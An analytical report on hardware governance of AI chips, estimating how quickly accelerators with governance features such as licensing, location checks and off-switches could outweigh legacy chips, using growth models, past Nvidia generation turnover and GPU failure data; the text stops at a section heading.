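# Accelerator useful life and the time for governed chips to dominate frontier compute

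## What is being forecast, and what counts as a governed chip

An accelerator is a data-center chip built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are accelerators. The developers of the most capable models link them into clusters, sometimes of more than 100,000 chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) traces the supply to a handful of companies, chiefly TSMC in fabrication, Nvidia in design and ASML in chipmaking machinery.

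Hardware governance takes advantage of that bottleneck. Its proponents want accelerators, or the equipment around them, to have functions that would let a government, an auditor or the parties to a treaty check what the chips are doing or stop them. These functions cover only the chips equipped with them, and manufacturers are shipping growing numbers of accelerators without them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that delay enlarges this pool of harder-to-govern chips.

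The forecast is for the date when chips with a given governance function will supply most of the computing power in question. The date depends on how fast new chips arrive and how long owners keep old ones. It also depends heavily on what "governed" and "most" mean, and proposals often define both terms loosely.

### The proposed features

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Several of them (cloud billing records, electricity metering and on-site inspection) don't need any special function on the chip, so they work as well on an old accelerator as on a new one. Five proposals place a function on the accelerator itself.

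Location verification estimates where a chip is from how long it takes to answer a cryptographic challenge sent by servers in known places. Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down after a set amount of work, until its operator gets a new cryptographic key from the licensor. Workload attestation has the chip sign records of its activity, such as the operations it performed or the hours it ran, so that an outsider can check an owner's account of a training run. Limits on chip-to-chip links cap how many accelerators can exchange data at high speed, which keeps an owner from building a cluster large enough to train the largest models. An off-switch disables a chip whose authorization has lapsed.

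Licensing and off-switches overlap because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded and offline in an unknown building. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes repeating a deadman's switch thousands of times across the chip. Each small "security block" guards a piece of essential logic and holds a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid license and falls by one with every operation. The block halts the logic it guards whenever the allowance is zero. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100.

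The other features also vary. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit links between chips: a fixed pod of chips that can communicate quickly only with one another, and a cap on the number of connected chips that a regulator could raise or lower after sale. Licensing schemes differ in severity. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, an unlicensed GPU would drop to 1% of its performance rather than shut down.

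### New silicon or a software update

A chip's circuits cannot change after manufacture, but engineers can replace its firmware, the low-level code that runs on them, years later. A firmware update can therefore add a governance feature to chips already in data centers if those chips have the circuits it relies on. Such a feature usually needs at least a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read and a check that blocks altered code. According to Ansari, the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, has both: Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, and the chip runs only firmware with a valid signature.

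Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, describe four ways to produce a modified accelerator: new software, new firmware, parts retrofitted to the server, and circuits integrated into the chip or its board. Software and firmware are the quickest, but their security depends on the security the device already has. A retrofit, such as a replacement network card that monitors the accelerator's traffic, is easier for an attacker to detach. Integrated circuits offer the best security and the best access to data, but they can't be added to an existing chip.

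Location checks are the least demanding mechanism. Ansari rates software versions as a near-term prospect, while strongly tamper-resistant versions still need research. Licensing can also begin in firmware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggested early firmware licenses for chips exported to places where the risk of diversion is high. Petrie had also proposed a firmware off-switch, but turned to embedded blocks because a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat the firmware version at a single point. The blocks avoid that weakness by spreading circuits across the chip, with the licensor's public key wired into them. Because the blocks are part of the hardware, an update cannot add them to an existing chip.

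Attestation and link limits fall between these cases. The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and link traffic, but Ansari judges these counters weak against a determined owner, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. The H100 also has dedicated circuits to encrypt the data it exchanges with its host computer. O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVLink, the faster connection between Nvidia's chips, would need its own encryption circuits before encryption could secure a limit on cluster size.

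The same name can therefore cover a weak version for old chips and a strong version for new ones. Whether the weak version is enough depends on who might try to defeat it. A regulator dealing with cooperative cloud companies may need only software, in which case replacing old chips hardly matters. Rival states that expect each other to cheat need protection against people who own the hardware and can take it apart, so it is much harder for them to avoid waiting for new chips.

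A chip's circuits limit what an update can add, and the manufacturer can choose to support fewer generations than the circuits allow. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which customers install to monitor their GPUs, runs on Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia offers the service's attestation function, which verifies that a GPU is genuine and its configuration untampered, only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, although Hopper chips can also produce attestation reports. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia planned to enable location estimates on Blackwell first, and that Blackwell has stronger attestation and security controls than earlier generations.

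### Present, active and enforced

A feature can be present without being active, or active without being enforced. It is present when the chip contains it, active when it is running on a chip in use, and enforced when somebody acts on the result, for instance by withholding a license or investigating a chip that has stopped responding to location checks.

CNAS recommended building features into chips early because they "need not be used immediately". Manufacturers might therefore ship capable chips for years with the feature dormant. If a government then ordered activation, the share of chips with an active feature would jump within weeks or months, without anyone replacing a chip. The size of the jump would depend on whether the manufacturer could switch the feature on remotely or owners had to install an update.

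Fleet Intelligence is present in this sense on a large part of the world's Nvidia chips, but it is active only where a customer has chosen to install it. Nvidia describes the software as read-only and says its GPUs contain no kill switches or hardware tracking technology. No outside party has to act on what the service reports.

Legislation can also separate the conditions. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill in November 2026. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a version for the House in June. It would oblige the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported accelerators. The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits of the buyer's site. The amendment does not direct the department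 to require kill switches, hardware changes for location checks, or any measures for chips inside the United States. An exporter could therefore satisfy such a law with accelerators that have no governance feature. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, plans a bill that would go further, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Under his bill, advanced GPUs would need a license to operate, verified before a chip could connect.

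The forecast counts governed chips, which are accelerators made with a specified governance feature that is active in use. Legacy chips are accelerators made without that feature. A chip with a dormant feature belongs to neither group until somebody activates it. The forecast does not cover enforcement, because enforcement depends on political choices that have little to do with how fast hardware turns over. Even if 90% of chips were governed, their reports could go unread.

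Under this definition, a chip is governed or legacy with respect to a named feature, so the same chip can be governed for location checks and legacy for embedded off-switches. A legacy chip remains legacy even if an update or retrofit later provides a substitute for the feature. If the substitute is good enough for a given purpose, nobody has to wait for legacy chips to be replaced, and the forecast is irrelevant to that purpose.

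### Three totals

Analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because a new accelerator may do several times the work of an old one. A chip that performs three times as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100 counts as three. The conversion is rough because the ratio changes with the number format the chips use, and it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster trains a large model.

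With that unit, "most" can refer to any of three totals:

- new shipments, the computing power that manufacturers deliver in a given period, of which the governed fraction is called coverage;
- the installed stock, the computing power of all accelerators in service at a given time;
- frontier training compute, the computing power that developers devote to training the largest models of the day. The research institute Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when published.

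A hypothetical fleet shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a country has 7,000 legacy chips in service, worth one H100-equivalent each, and 1,000 governed chips worth three each. Manufacturers delivered 600 of the governed chips and 200 of the legacy chips in the latest quarter. The country's only frontier developer is training a model on 400 governed chips and 800 legacy chips.

| Total | Governed (H100-equivalents) | Legacy (H100-equivalents) | Governed share |
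|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New shipments, latest quarter | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Installed stock | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| Frontier training | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |

By count, only one chip in eight is governed. An official could truthfully announce that nine-tenths of new computing power is governed, even though seven-tenths of the power in service is not. The training share is the least stable of the three because it depends on where one developer runs one job. It would fall to zero if the developer moved the run entirely onto older chips, and rise to 100% if the developer moved it entirely onto governed chips, which have enough capacity for it. Neither move would change shipments or stock.

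The crossover is the point when governed chips pass half of a stated total, either the installed stock or frontier training compute. In the invented country, governed chips have passed half of training compute but not half of the stock. Which crossover matters depends on the policy's aim. For a treaty that restricts only the largest training runs, the training share is what mainly matters, provided developers cannot move those runs back to legacy chips. For a rule against smuggling, or against harmful uses that need only a modest cluster, the share of the stock matters.

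Published estimates do not all use the same endpoint. Petrie and Aarne estimate how long governed hardware would take to displace older accelerators from frontier development. That is a stricter threshold than governed chips supplying more than half of training compute, and it does not specify how many older chips would still be in use elsewhere.

### The quantities behind the date

The result depends on six quantities, including the start date, coverage, the ramp and growth in computing power. The start date is when the first governed chips ship, which depends on how long the feature takes to develop. Coverage may stay below 100% for a long time, for example if a rule applies only to exports or exempts some manufacturers. The ramp is the time a new chip design takes to go from first shipments to most of its maker's output, while the maker still ships older designs without the feature. Growth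 in computing power reduces the legacy chips' share of the total even if owners never discard one, and a short formula links growth to the governed share.

Retirement, the rate at which legacy chips leave service, depends on their useful life, which can mean three things. Physical life is the time until a chip fails. Accounting life is the period over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts. Economic life is how long the chip is worth running, given what its output earns and what its electricity, space and upkeep cost. A company that writes its accelerators off over six years might unplug them after four because newer chips would make better use of the same electricity supply, or run them for nine because customers still pay for the output. Accounting life is evidence of how long the company expects to use its chips, but it does not determine when they leave service, and the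 company may be wrong or have other reasons for choosing a longer or shorter period.

Allocation to training is the share of each generation's computing power that developers use to train frontier models. It can change much faster than the stock of chips. A chip design's frontier lifespan runs from its release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. After that, the chips can still be profitable for years, running finished models or training smaller ones.

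## How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

Suppose every accelerator shipped after a certain date is governed and no older ones are retired. Governed chips then reach half of the installed stock when the stock has doubled since that date, which takes about nine months if it grows 2.5 times a year. It would take less time if older chips were retired, and more if some new chips were not governed.

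### The share formula

Suppose manufacturers deliver computing power at a rate that grows continuously at g per year. The delivery rate s years after the start date is then A·e^(gs), where A is the rate on the start date and negative s refers to earlier years. If the rate grows 2.5-fold each year, g is ln 2.5, or about 0.916. Every chip serves for exactly L years. From the start date onward, a fixed fraction p of new computing power, called the coverage, is governed.

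The stock at time t consists of everything delivered in the previous L years. Integrating deliveries from t − L to t gives

Stock(t) = (A/g) · e^(gt) · (1 − e^(−gL)).

The governed part is the fraction p of everything delivered since the start. As long as no governed chip has reached the end of its life, it amounts to

Governed(t) = p · (A/g) · (e^(gt) − 1).

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the governed share:

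Share(t) = p(1 − e^(−gt)) / (1 − e^(−gL)) until t = L, and p afterwards.

The term 1 − e^(−gt) is the fraction of all computing power ever delivered that arrived after the start. The denominator corrects for retired chips and equals 1 if chips last forever. At t = L, the last chips from before the start retire, the two terms become equal, and the share settles at p.

The share never exceeds p, because the bracket in the numerator never exceeds the denominator. Coverage of half or less therefore never produces a majority, however fast the stock grows or owners scrap old chips. At exactly 50% coverage, governed chips reach half of the stock after L years and stay there.

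Setting the share to one half and solving for t gives the crossover:

t = −(1/g) · ln(1 − (1 − e^(−gL)) / 2p).

With full coverage (p = 1), the wait in months is as follows.

| Annual growth of deliveries | Three-year life | Six-year life | Unlimited life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.3 times | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2.5 times | 8.3 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 times | 12.8 | 18.0 | 20.5 |
| 1.3 times | 14.5 | 23.1 | 31.7 |
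| No growth | 18 | 36 | never |

Without growth, the formula reduces to p·t/L, so full coverage produces a crossover after half the service life. With growth of 2.5 times a year, assuming a three-year life instead of an unlimited one moves the crossover by less than a month, because chips more than three years old account for only 6% of all the computing power ever delivered. With growth of 1.3 times a year, they account for 46%, so their retirement has a large effect on the crossover.

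Growth determines the date of the crossover, so service life mainly affects how long legacy chips remain in use afterwards. Three years after the start, again with growth of 2.5 times a year, legacy chips are gone if chips last three years and make up 6% of the stock if chips last six. In the six-year case, the total stock has grown so much that this 6% represents 94% of the computing power in service on the start date. So much of it is still running because about 60% was less than a year old at the start and retires only in the sixth year.

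In practice, chips retire at different ages. If a constant fraction leaves service each year, at a continuous rate d, the governed share under full coverage becomes 1 − e^(−(g+d)t), so the retirement rate adds to the growth rate. Losses of 10% a year would shorten the time to crossover from nine months to 8.2.

Coverage has a larger effect. With unlimited life and growth of 2.5 times a year, 80% coverage delays the crossover from 9.1 months to about 13, and 60% coverage delays it to more than 23. The delay grows steeply as coverage falls toward 50%, because the governed share then levels off just above the 50% it has to reach.

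Phasing in coverage gradually also delays the crossover. Suppose coverage rises in a straight line from zero to 100% over the first year. The legacy chips shipped during that year add to the stock that governed chips must outgrow. With growth of 2.5 times a year and unlimited chip life, the crossover comes after about 15.5 months. That is a little over six months later than with full coverage from the start, a far larger difference than any plausible change in service life would make.

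### Growth rates and the size of the stock

Chipmakers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so the growth rate here is based on estimates by Epoch AI. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models, partly using remarks in earnings calls, and then divides by estimated prices. It estimates Google's volumes from Google's payments to Broadcom, its partner in producing TPUs. It relies on a company disclosure and data-center evidence for Amazon, and on outside analysts for Huawei.

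Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts these numbers into H100-equivalents using peak 8-bit operations. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. An error that inflates the estimates for all chips by the same factor would not change the governed share, but an error that favors one generation over another could distort a crossover date. The best check for that second kind of error comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who put the company's sales outside China through October 2025 at 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

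The database counts all chips sold, including those since retired. Epoch expects retirements to make little difference to the total because, with growth of 2.5 times a year, the last two years of deliveries make up 84% of everything ever delivered. The delay between delivery and use affects the forecast more. If operators need four months to install new chips and find electricity for them, governed chips pass half of the computing power in operation four months later than the formula suggests when time is counted from the first shipment.

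Some of Epoch's published growth rates describe new chip shipments, and others describe the installed stock. Under steady exponential growth, both grow at the same rate. When shipment growth changes, growth in the stock follows with a delay, because much of the stock was shipped in earlier quarters.

The longest series covers only Nvidia chips. Epoch AI found that the stock of these chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019 to the end of 2024. The series evidently accounts for some retirement, because its figure for the computing power of Volta chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, falls by about a quarter during 2023.

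Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 across all major chipmakers, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch describes this as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to the number of H100-equivalents sold each quarter. The sales data start in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google, and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch judged the missing sales too small to affect the trend much. With full coverage and unlimited chip life, the crossover time varies only from about 6 to 8.4 months across the interval.

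Growth has since slowed. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that quarterly deliveries had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Deliveries grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release, and that surge raises the average since 2022. Epoch AI also saw signs of a further slowdown within the period since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations.

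*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, November 2026), the most recent measure of the stock, estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the year to mid-2026. Summing Epoch's chip-by-chip estimates shows that it grew about 3.5 times the year before. The stock's growth has therefore slowed to nearly the same pace as that of deliveries, so the formula's assumption of steady growth fits 2026 better than 2023 or 2024.

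| Measure | Type | Period | Annual growth | Crossover in months (full coverage, unlimited life) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia chips in service | Stock | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3 times | 10.0 |
| Quarterly sales, all major makers | Flow | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 times | 7.0 |
| Quarterly sales, all major makers | Flow | 2024 to 2026 | 2.5 times | 9.1 |
| Total capacity, all major makers | Stock | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 8.7 |

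The same chip-by-chip estimates add up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 and 16.5 million at the end of September 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold 3.4 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, and that these made up roughly 40% of all AI computing power. Since a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100s, that puts the total at about 21 million H100-equivalents. Applying Li's growth factor to the mid-2025 sum gives about 33 million in mid-2026, the latest total that these estimates support. Because the estimates are uncertain, this total could easily be off by several million.

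The date also depends on how computing power is measured. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. New chips are better suited to running agents than their peak arithmetic speed suggests. Measured by agent capacity, governed chips would pass half of the stock in about five and a half months.

One owner's fleet can turn over faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, because its data-center power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 and its hardware became more efficient. At that rate, a fleet doubles every six months. The companies most likely to train frontier models may therefore reach the crossover well before the world does, provided they receive governed chips in the same proportion as other buyers.

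### How earlier generations took over

The spread of a new chip generation is a natural test of how quickly governed chips could come to dominate. A governance feature built into silicon, like a new generation's circuits, exists only in newly made chips, so its share of the stock has to rise in the same way. Since 2020, Nvidia's Ampere generation (the A100 and its variants) has displaced Volta, Hopper has displaced Ampere, and Blackwell has displaced Hopper.

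The table shows each generation's percentage share of Nvidia's computing power by the number of quarters since it first appeared in the data. The Ampere and Hopper rows come from Epoch's series on chips in service. The Blackwell row comes from summing Epoch's sales estimates since 2022.

| Generation | First quarter | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ampere (from 2020 Q2) | 4 | 3 | 24 | 36 | 49 | 59 |
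| Hopper (from 2023 Q1) | 3 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 49 | 59 |
| Blackwell (from 2024 Q4) | 11 | 29 | 42 | 54 | – | – |

Ampere's share rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2020 to 59% in the third quarter of 2021, and Hopper's rose from 3% in the first quarter of 2023 to 59% in the second quarter of 2024. Both reached 50% about a year after they first appeared in the data.

That is somewhat slower than full coverage from the first day would imply. The stock of Nvidia compute grew by a factor of 3.2 during Ampere's five quarters and 2.4 during Hopper's, doubling in roughly 9 and 12 months. Ampere was late because Nvidia kept selling Volta, which accounts for all the growth in the table in the third quarter of 2020.

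Hopper appears to have taken over on schedule only because the table starts after deliveries began. Nvidia was already shipping H100s by October 2022, so the takeover lasted about 18 months from the first deliveries. With a one-year ramp, the formula gives 18 months at the growth rate of that period. For Ampere it gives about 15 months, a little longer than the takeover lasted. A one-year ramp is therefore a reasonable approximation for these two generations, though it may slightly overestimate the takeover time.

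Blackwell was faster. It supplied about a third of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and nearly 70% of its data-center computing revenue in the next. Hopper sales continued through late 2025, but Blackwell made up 79% of the computing power that Nvidia sold in the year from October 2024. Nvidia's cumulative total grew 3.1 times in that year. Assuming 79% coverage, that growth rate and unlimited chip life, the formula gives a crossover at 10.6 months, compared with about 11 in the sales data. The two figures agree partly because the coverage and growth rate come from that same year, but the match suggests that a single average for coverage can approximate an uneven transition. If Huang's count of Blackwell chips is right and Epoch's is too low, the crossover came about a month earlier.

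In Epoch's model, there were 2.54 million Blackwell chips in October 2025, compared with 4.3 million H100s and H200s. Blackwell still provided more computing power because each chip did about 2.5 times as much. A governance feature that arrives with a large performance improvement gains share of computing power for the same reason, whereas a maker that added the feature to an existing design could gain share only by shipping more chips.

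Blackwell also shows how coverage limits the share of total computing power that new chips can reach. It made up 35% of the stock of computing power from all makers, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, at the end of September 2025 and roughly 40% at year-end. Over its first four quarters, it accounted for 49% of the computing power sold worldwide. If that share of sales had continued, Blackwell would never have become the majority of the world's stock, even though it became the majority of Nvidia's in eleven months. A requirement that applied only to one company's latest design would face the same limit, and realistic coverage could be lower still.

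Nvidia's Ampere generation lost its majority about a year after its successor, Hopper, began to appear in Epoch's data. Epoch also notes that older generations tend to fall below half of the total around four years after their introduction, but that period starts with the older generation's release rather than its successor's. Nvidia first shipped the A100, an Ampere chip, in June 2020, and Ampere's share dropped below half in the first quarter of 2024, more than three and a half years later. For most of that time Ampere had no successor on the market, and its share kept growing until it peaked at 87% at the end of 2022.

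The four years thus consist of two or three years in which a generation is the newest, plus about a year in which the next one overtakes it. For governed chips, only the second part counts as waiting, because the wait is measured from when they first ship. The first part has also shortened as Nvidia releases new designs more often. Hopper fell below half of Nvidia's computing power in the third quarter of 2025, less than three years after its first shipments.

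Ampere's share rose and then fell because a different design replaced it. The governed share, however, continues to rise toward the level of coverage if every later design keeps the governance feature, because all of those designs count as governed.

Nvidia had started shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, by October 2026 but had recorded no revenue from them in the quarter that ended in July, according to Epoch. If Rubin takes 11 to 18 months to pass half of Nvidia's stock, as its predecessors did, it will do so between the second half of 2027 and the spring of 2028. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huang made this promise in July but did not address rumors that a later rack design, Kyber, had slipped from 2027 to 2028. A similar delay to the first governed design would postpone the start date and give makers more time to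 enlarge the legacy stock.

### What could slow growth

The crossover comes early because deliveries grow so fast, but several things could end that growth. The computing power delivered in a quarter equals the money spent on chips times their performance per dollar. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar had risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At that rate, spending must rise about 68% a year for deliveries to keep growing 2.5 times a year.

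Spending on the chips that Epoch tracks, in constant 2025 dollars, rose from $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2023 to $38.5 billion a year later and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Annual growth thus slowed from 150% to 56%. Better chips offset much of this slowdown. As buyers switched to Blackwell, the average dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more performance than in 2024. In 2023 and early 2024, when Hopper dominated purchases, performance per dollar had improved by only 6% a year. Computing power grows in bursts as new chip generations arrive, so a governance feature that ships at the start of a burst would spread faster than the average growth rate implies.

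The events of 2026 have made **financing** the most visible limit. On Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, Juniewicz projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on reserves to keep building at the same pace. AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn, and Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and slower data-center construction. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise new money, though they do not cancel orders.

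Even if spending stopped rising, deliveries would still grow about 1.5-fold a year as long as performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate. For deliveries to grow only 1.3-fold a year, spending would have to shrink by about 13% annually. Deliveries would stop growing if spending fell by a third every year.

**Memory** limits how many chips can be made. Each accelerator needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Venkat Somala, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, identified this memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins it to the processor, as the bottlenecks on production in 2025. If the number of chips made each year stayed constant, the computing power delivered would still grow with the performance of each chip, which has risen about 1.6 times a year since 2015 according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*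 (2026). Actual growth would probably be slower, because newer chips also need more memory. A B300, for example, has about 100 gigabytes more than a B200. Supply can also recover suddenly. Somala and Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that the TPU computing power Broadcom delivered doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Electricity supply limits how many chips operators can run. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so data centers that added the same number of megawatts every year could still install about 1.4 times as much new computing power as the year before. Scarce power also gives owners a reason to replace old chips early, which would partly offset the effect of slower growth on how quickly new chips outweigh old ones.

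A plateau in any one of these inputs would therefore leave deliveries growing by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 a year. The formula then puts the crossover at 12 to 14 months with a three-year life and at 16 to 20 months with a six-year life. These figures depend on chips continuing to improve at past rates, which is not assured. One source of improvement, arithmetic with shorter and less precise numbers, is nearly exhausted because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

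The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its depth. The formula's figures for slower growth apply to an industry that has grown slowly for years and built up a large stock relative to its annual deliveries. In 2026, the industry has been growing quickly and its stock is small relative to annual deliveries. If deliveries grew 2.5 times a year until governed chips appeared and then stayed flat, the crossover would come after 13 months with unlimited life, only four months later than under continued growth. If growth fell to 1.3 times a year three years before governed chips appeared, the wait would be nearly two years, because legacy chips would have accumulated during those three years while annual deliveries grew slowly.

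A slump in deliveries would delay the crossover more than a plateau would. If deliveries halved on the start date and stayed at that level, the crossover would take about 19 months with a three-year life and 25 months with a six-year life. In that case, how quickly old chips fail or owners discard them would shift the date by half a year.

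## How long accelerators run before they fail

Accelerators often malfunction but seldom fail permanently. The best public records suggest that roughly 1% to 4% of a fleet fails permanently each year, which would leave about three-quarters or more of the chips working after seven years. Two widely cited figures are more pessimistic. The 9% annual failure rate comes from counting interruptions to a training run at Meta, and the three-year maximum life comes from an anonymous remark.

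### Faults, repairs and replacements

Many serious faults begin in the chip's memory. Heat, cosmic rays, manufacturing defects or wear can flip a stored bit. Error-correcting circuits repair a single flipped bit, but they can only detect a double-bit error, which usually crashes the program using that memory. Since the A100, Nvidia has included spare rows of memory that permanently replace rows with such errors when the GPU next resets. Nvidia allows up to 512 of these replacements, whereas its older GPUs could take at most 64 faulty pages of memory out of use.

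Connections fail too. A GPU "falls off the bus" when its host computer can no longer reach it, often because a connector is loose or repeated heating and cooling has weakened a contact. Errors on the links between GPUs can stop several at once. A firmware bug or a demanding workload can also make the small processor that manages each GPU hang until somebody reboots the server.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) tracked such faults on Delta, a system with 448 A100s and 608 H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, and the staff replaced four chips, which had failed to start up. The H100s logged 1,821 critical errors in 146 days, and the staff replaced two chips with memory faults that the spare rows could not fix.

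The other errors caused downtime but did not permanently disable any chips. In November 2024 a memory error on an H100 ended a user's job, and a reboot returned the server to service within about two minutes. After an A100's management processor hung in October 2022, the server was unavailable for 23 hours while staff let other jobs finish and then rebooted it. Only a chip's replacement indicates that it has failed permanently, since a job can be interrupted or a fault repaired without the loss of the chip.

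Faults are most frequent when a system is new. While the staff were still testing Delta and replacing defective parts, it had a critical error every nine minutes on average. In regular operation, the interval was 1.4 hours for the A100s. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, attributed 99% of the worst class of memory errors, some 38,000 in all, to a single GPU. Failure rates usually follow what engineers call a bathtub curve. They start high as defective parts give out, level off for a long time, then rise as the remaining parts wear out. Delta's error rate showed no upward trend during regular operation, so the A100s had apparently not reached that final rise after two and a half years.

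### Where the 9% comes from

The 9% figure is based on a table in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta blamed 148 of these interruptions on faulty GPUs and 72 on their high-bandwidth memory. Dividing by the number of GPUs and scaling up to a year gives

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1%.

(The table gives the share of faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 is 35% of 419. The counts in the table add up to exactly 419, so the percentage is probably the slip.)

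The arithmetic is correct, but it gives a rate of interruptions rather than of permanent GPU failures. In this kind of training, all the GPUs advance in step, so one fault can force the whole job to restart from its last saved state. Automated tools handled nearly all of these restarts, and Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. A GPU that stopped the job might have worked again after a reset, and a single faulty machine could stop the job repeatedly. In a later Meta job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven servers.

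That later job also shows how quickly the figure can change. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about 10.5 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs and high-bandwidth memory caused 205 of the 678 interruptions, so the calculation that gave 9.1% for Llama 3 gives 3.2% for this job.

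Almost all of the decline came from interruptions blamed on faulty GPUs, which fell from 6.1% to 0.8% a year. Those blamed on memory fell only from 3.0% to 2.4%. Salpekar and colleagues credit their fixes for specific failure modes and their aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. Such measures would not have reduced wear, so wear cannot have caused most of the original 6.1%. The 0.8% figure isn't a replacement rate either, because isolating a bad GPU before it stops the job lowers the number of interruptions without saving the chip.

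Other training logs would imply even higher chip death rates if every failure were permanent. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites one to two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained the BLOOM model, or 14% to 27% of them a year. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or 29,000 a year. They are concerned with lost time. If each restart takes ten minutes, the cluster does useful work for only 44% of the day.

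### Replacement rates

Delta's records come much closer to measuring how often chips fail permanently. They show four replacements among 448 A100s over 895 days, or 0.36% a year, and two among 608 H100s over 146 days, or 0.82% a year. With so few replacements, the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s.

Delta's chips were also under little strain. Liquid cooling kept their average temperature at 37 to 40°C, and the GPUs were in use only 41% to 51% of the time. The counts begin after the testing phase, so they leave out chips that were defective on arrival.

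More demanding workloads seem to make GPUs fail more often. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters. One has about 16,000 A100s and trains large language models among other things, and the other has about 8,000 and serves mainly vision research. Staff swapped out GPUs on the larger cluster at about three times the rate of the smaller one. The clusters were almost equally busy, at 83% and 85% of capacity, so Kokolis and colleagues suspect that the larger one's workloads strain the GPUs more. Tripling the rate for Delta's H100s to account for heavier workloads would give about 2.5% a year.

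The same clusters show why general failure counts are a poor guide to lifespan. The larger one averaged 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, equivalent to 30% per GPU per year, but this includes network and file system problems. Within a year, a driver bug, a new health check and a few bad network links moved the rate between about 2.5 and 17.5. The rate would not have come back down if worn-out chips had caused the increases.

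### Heat and age on Titan

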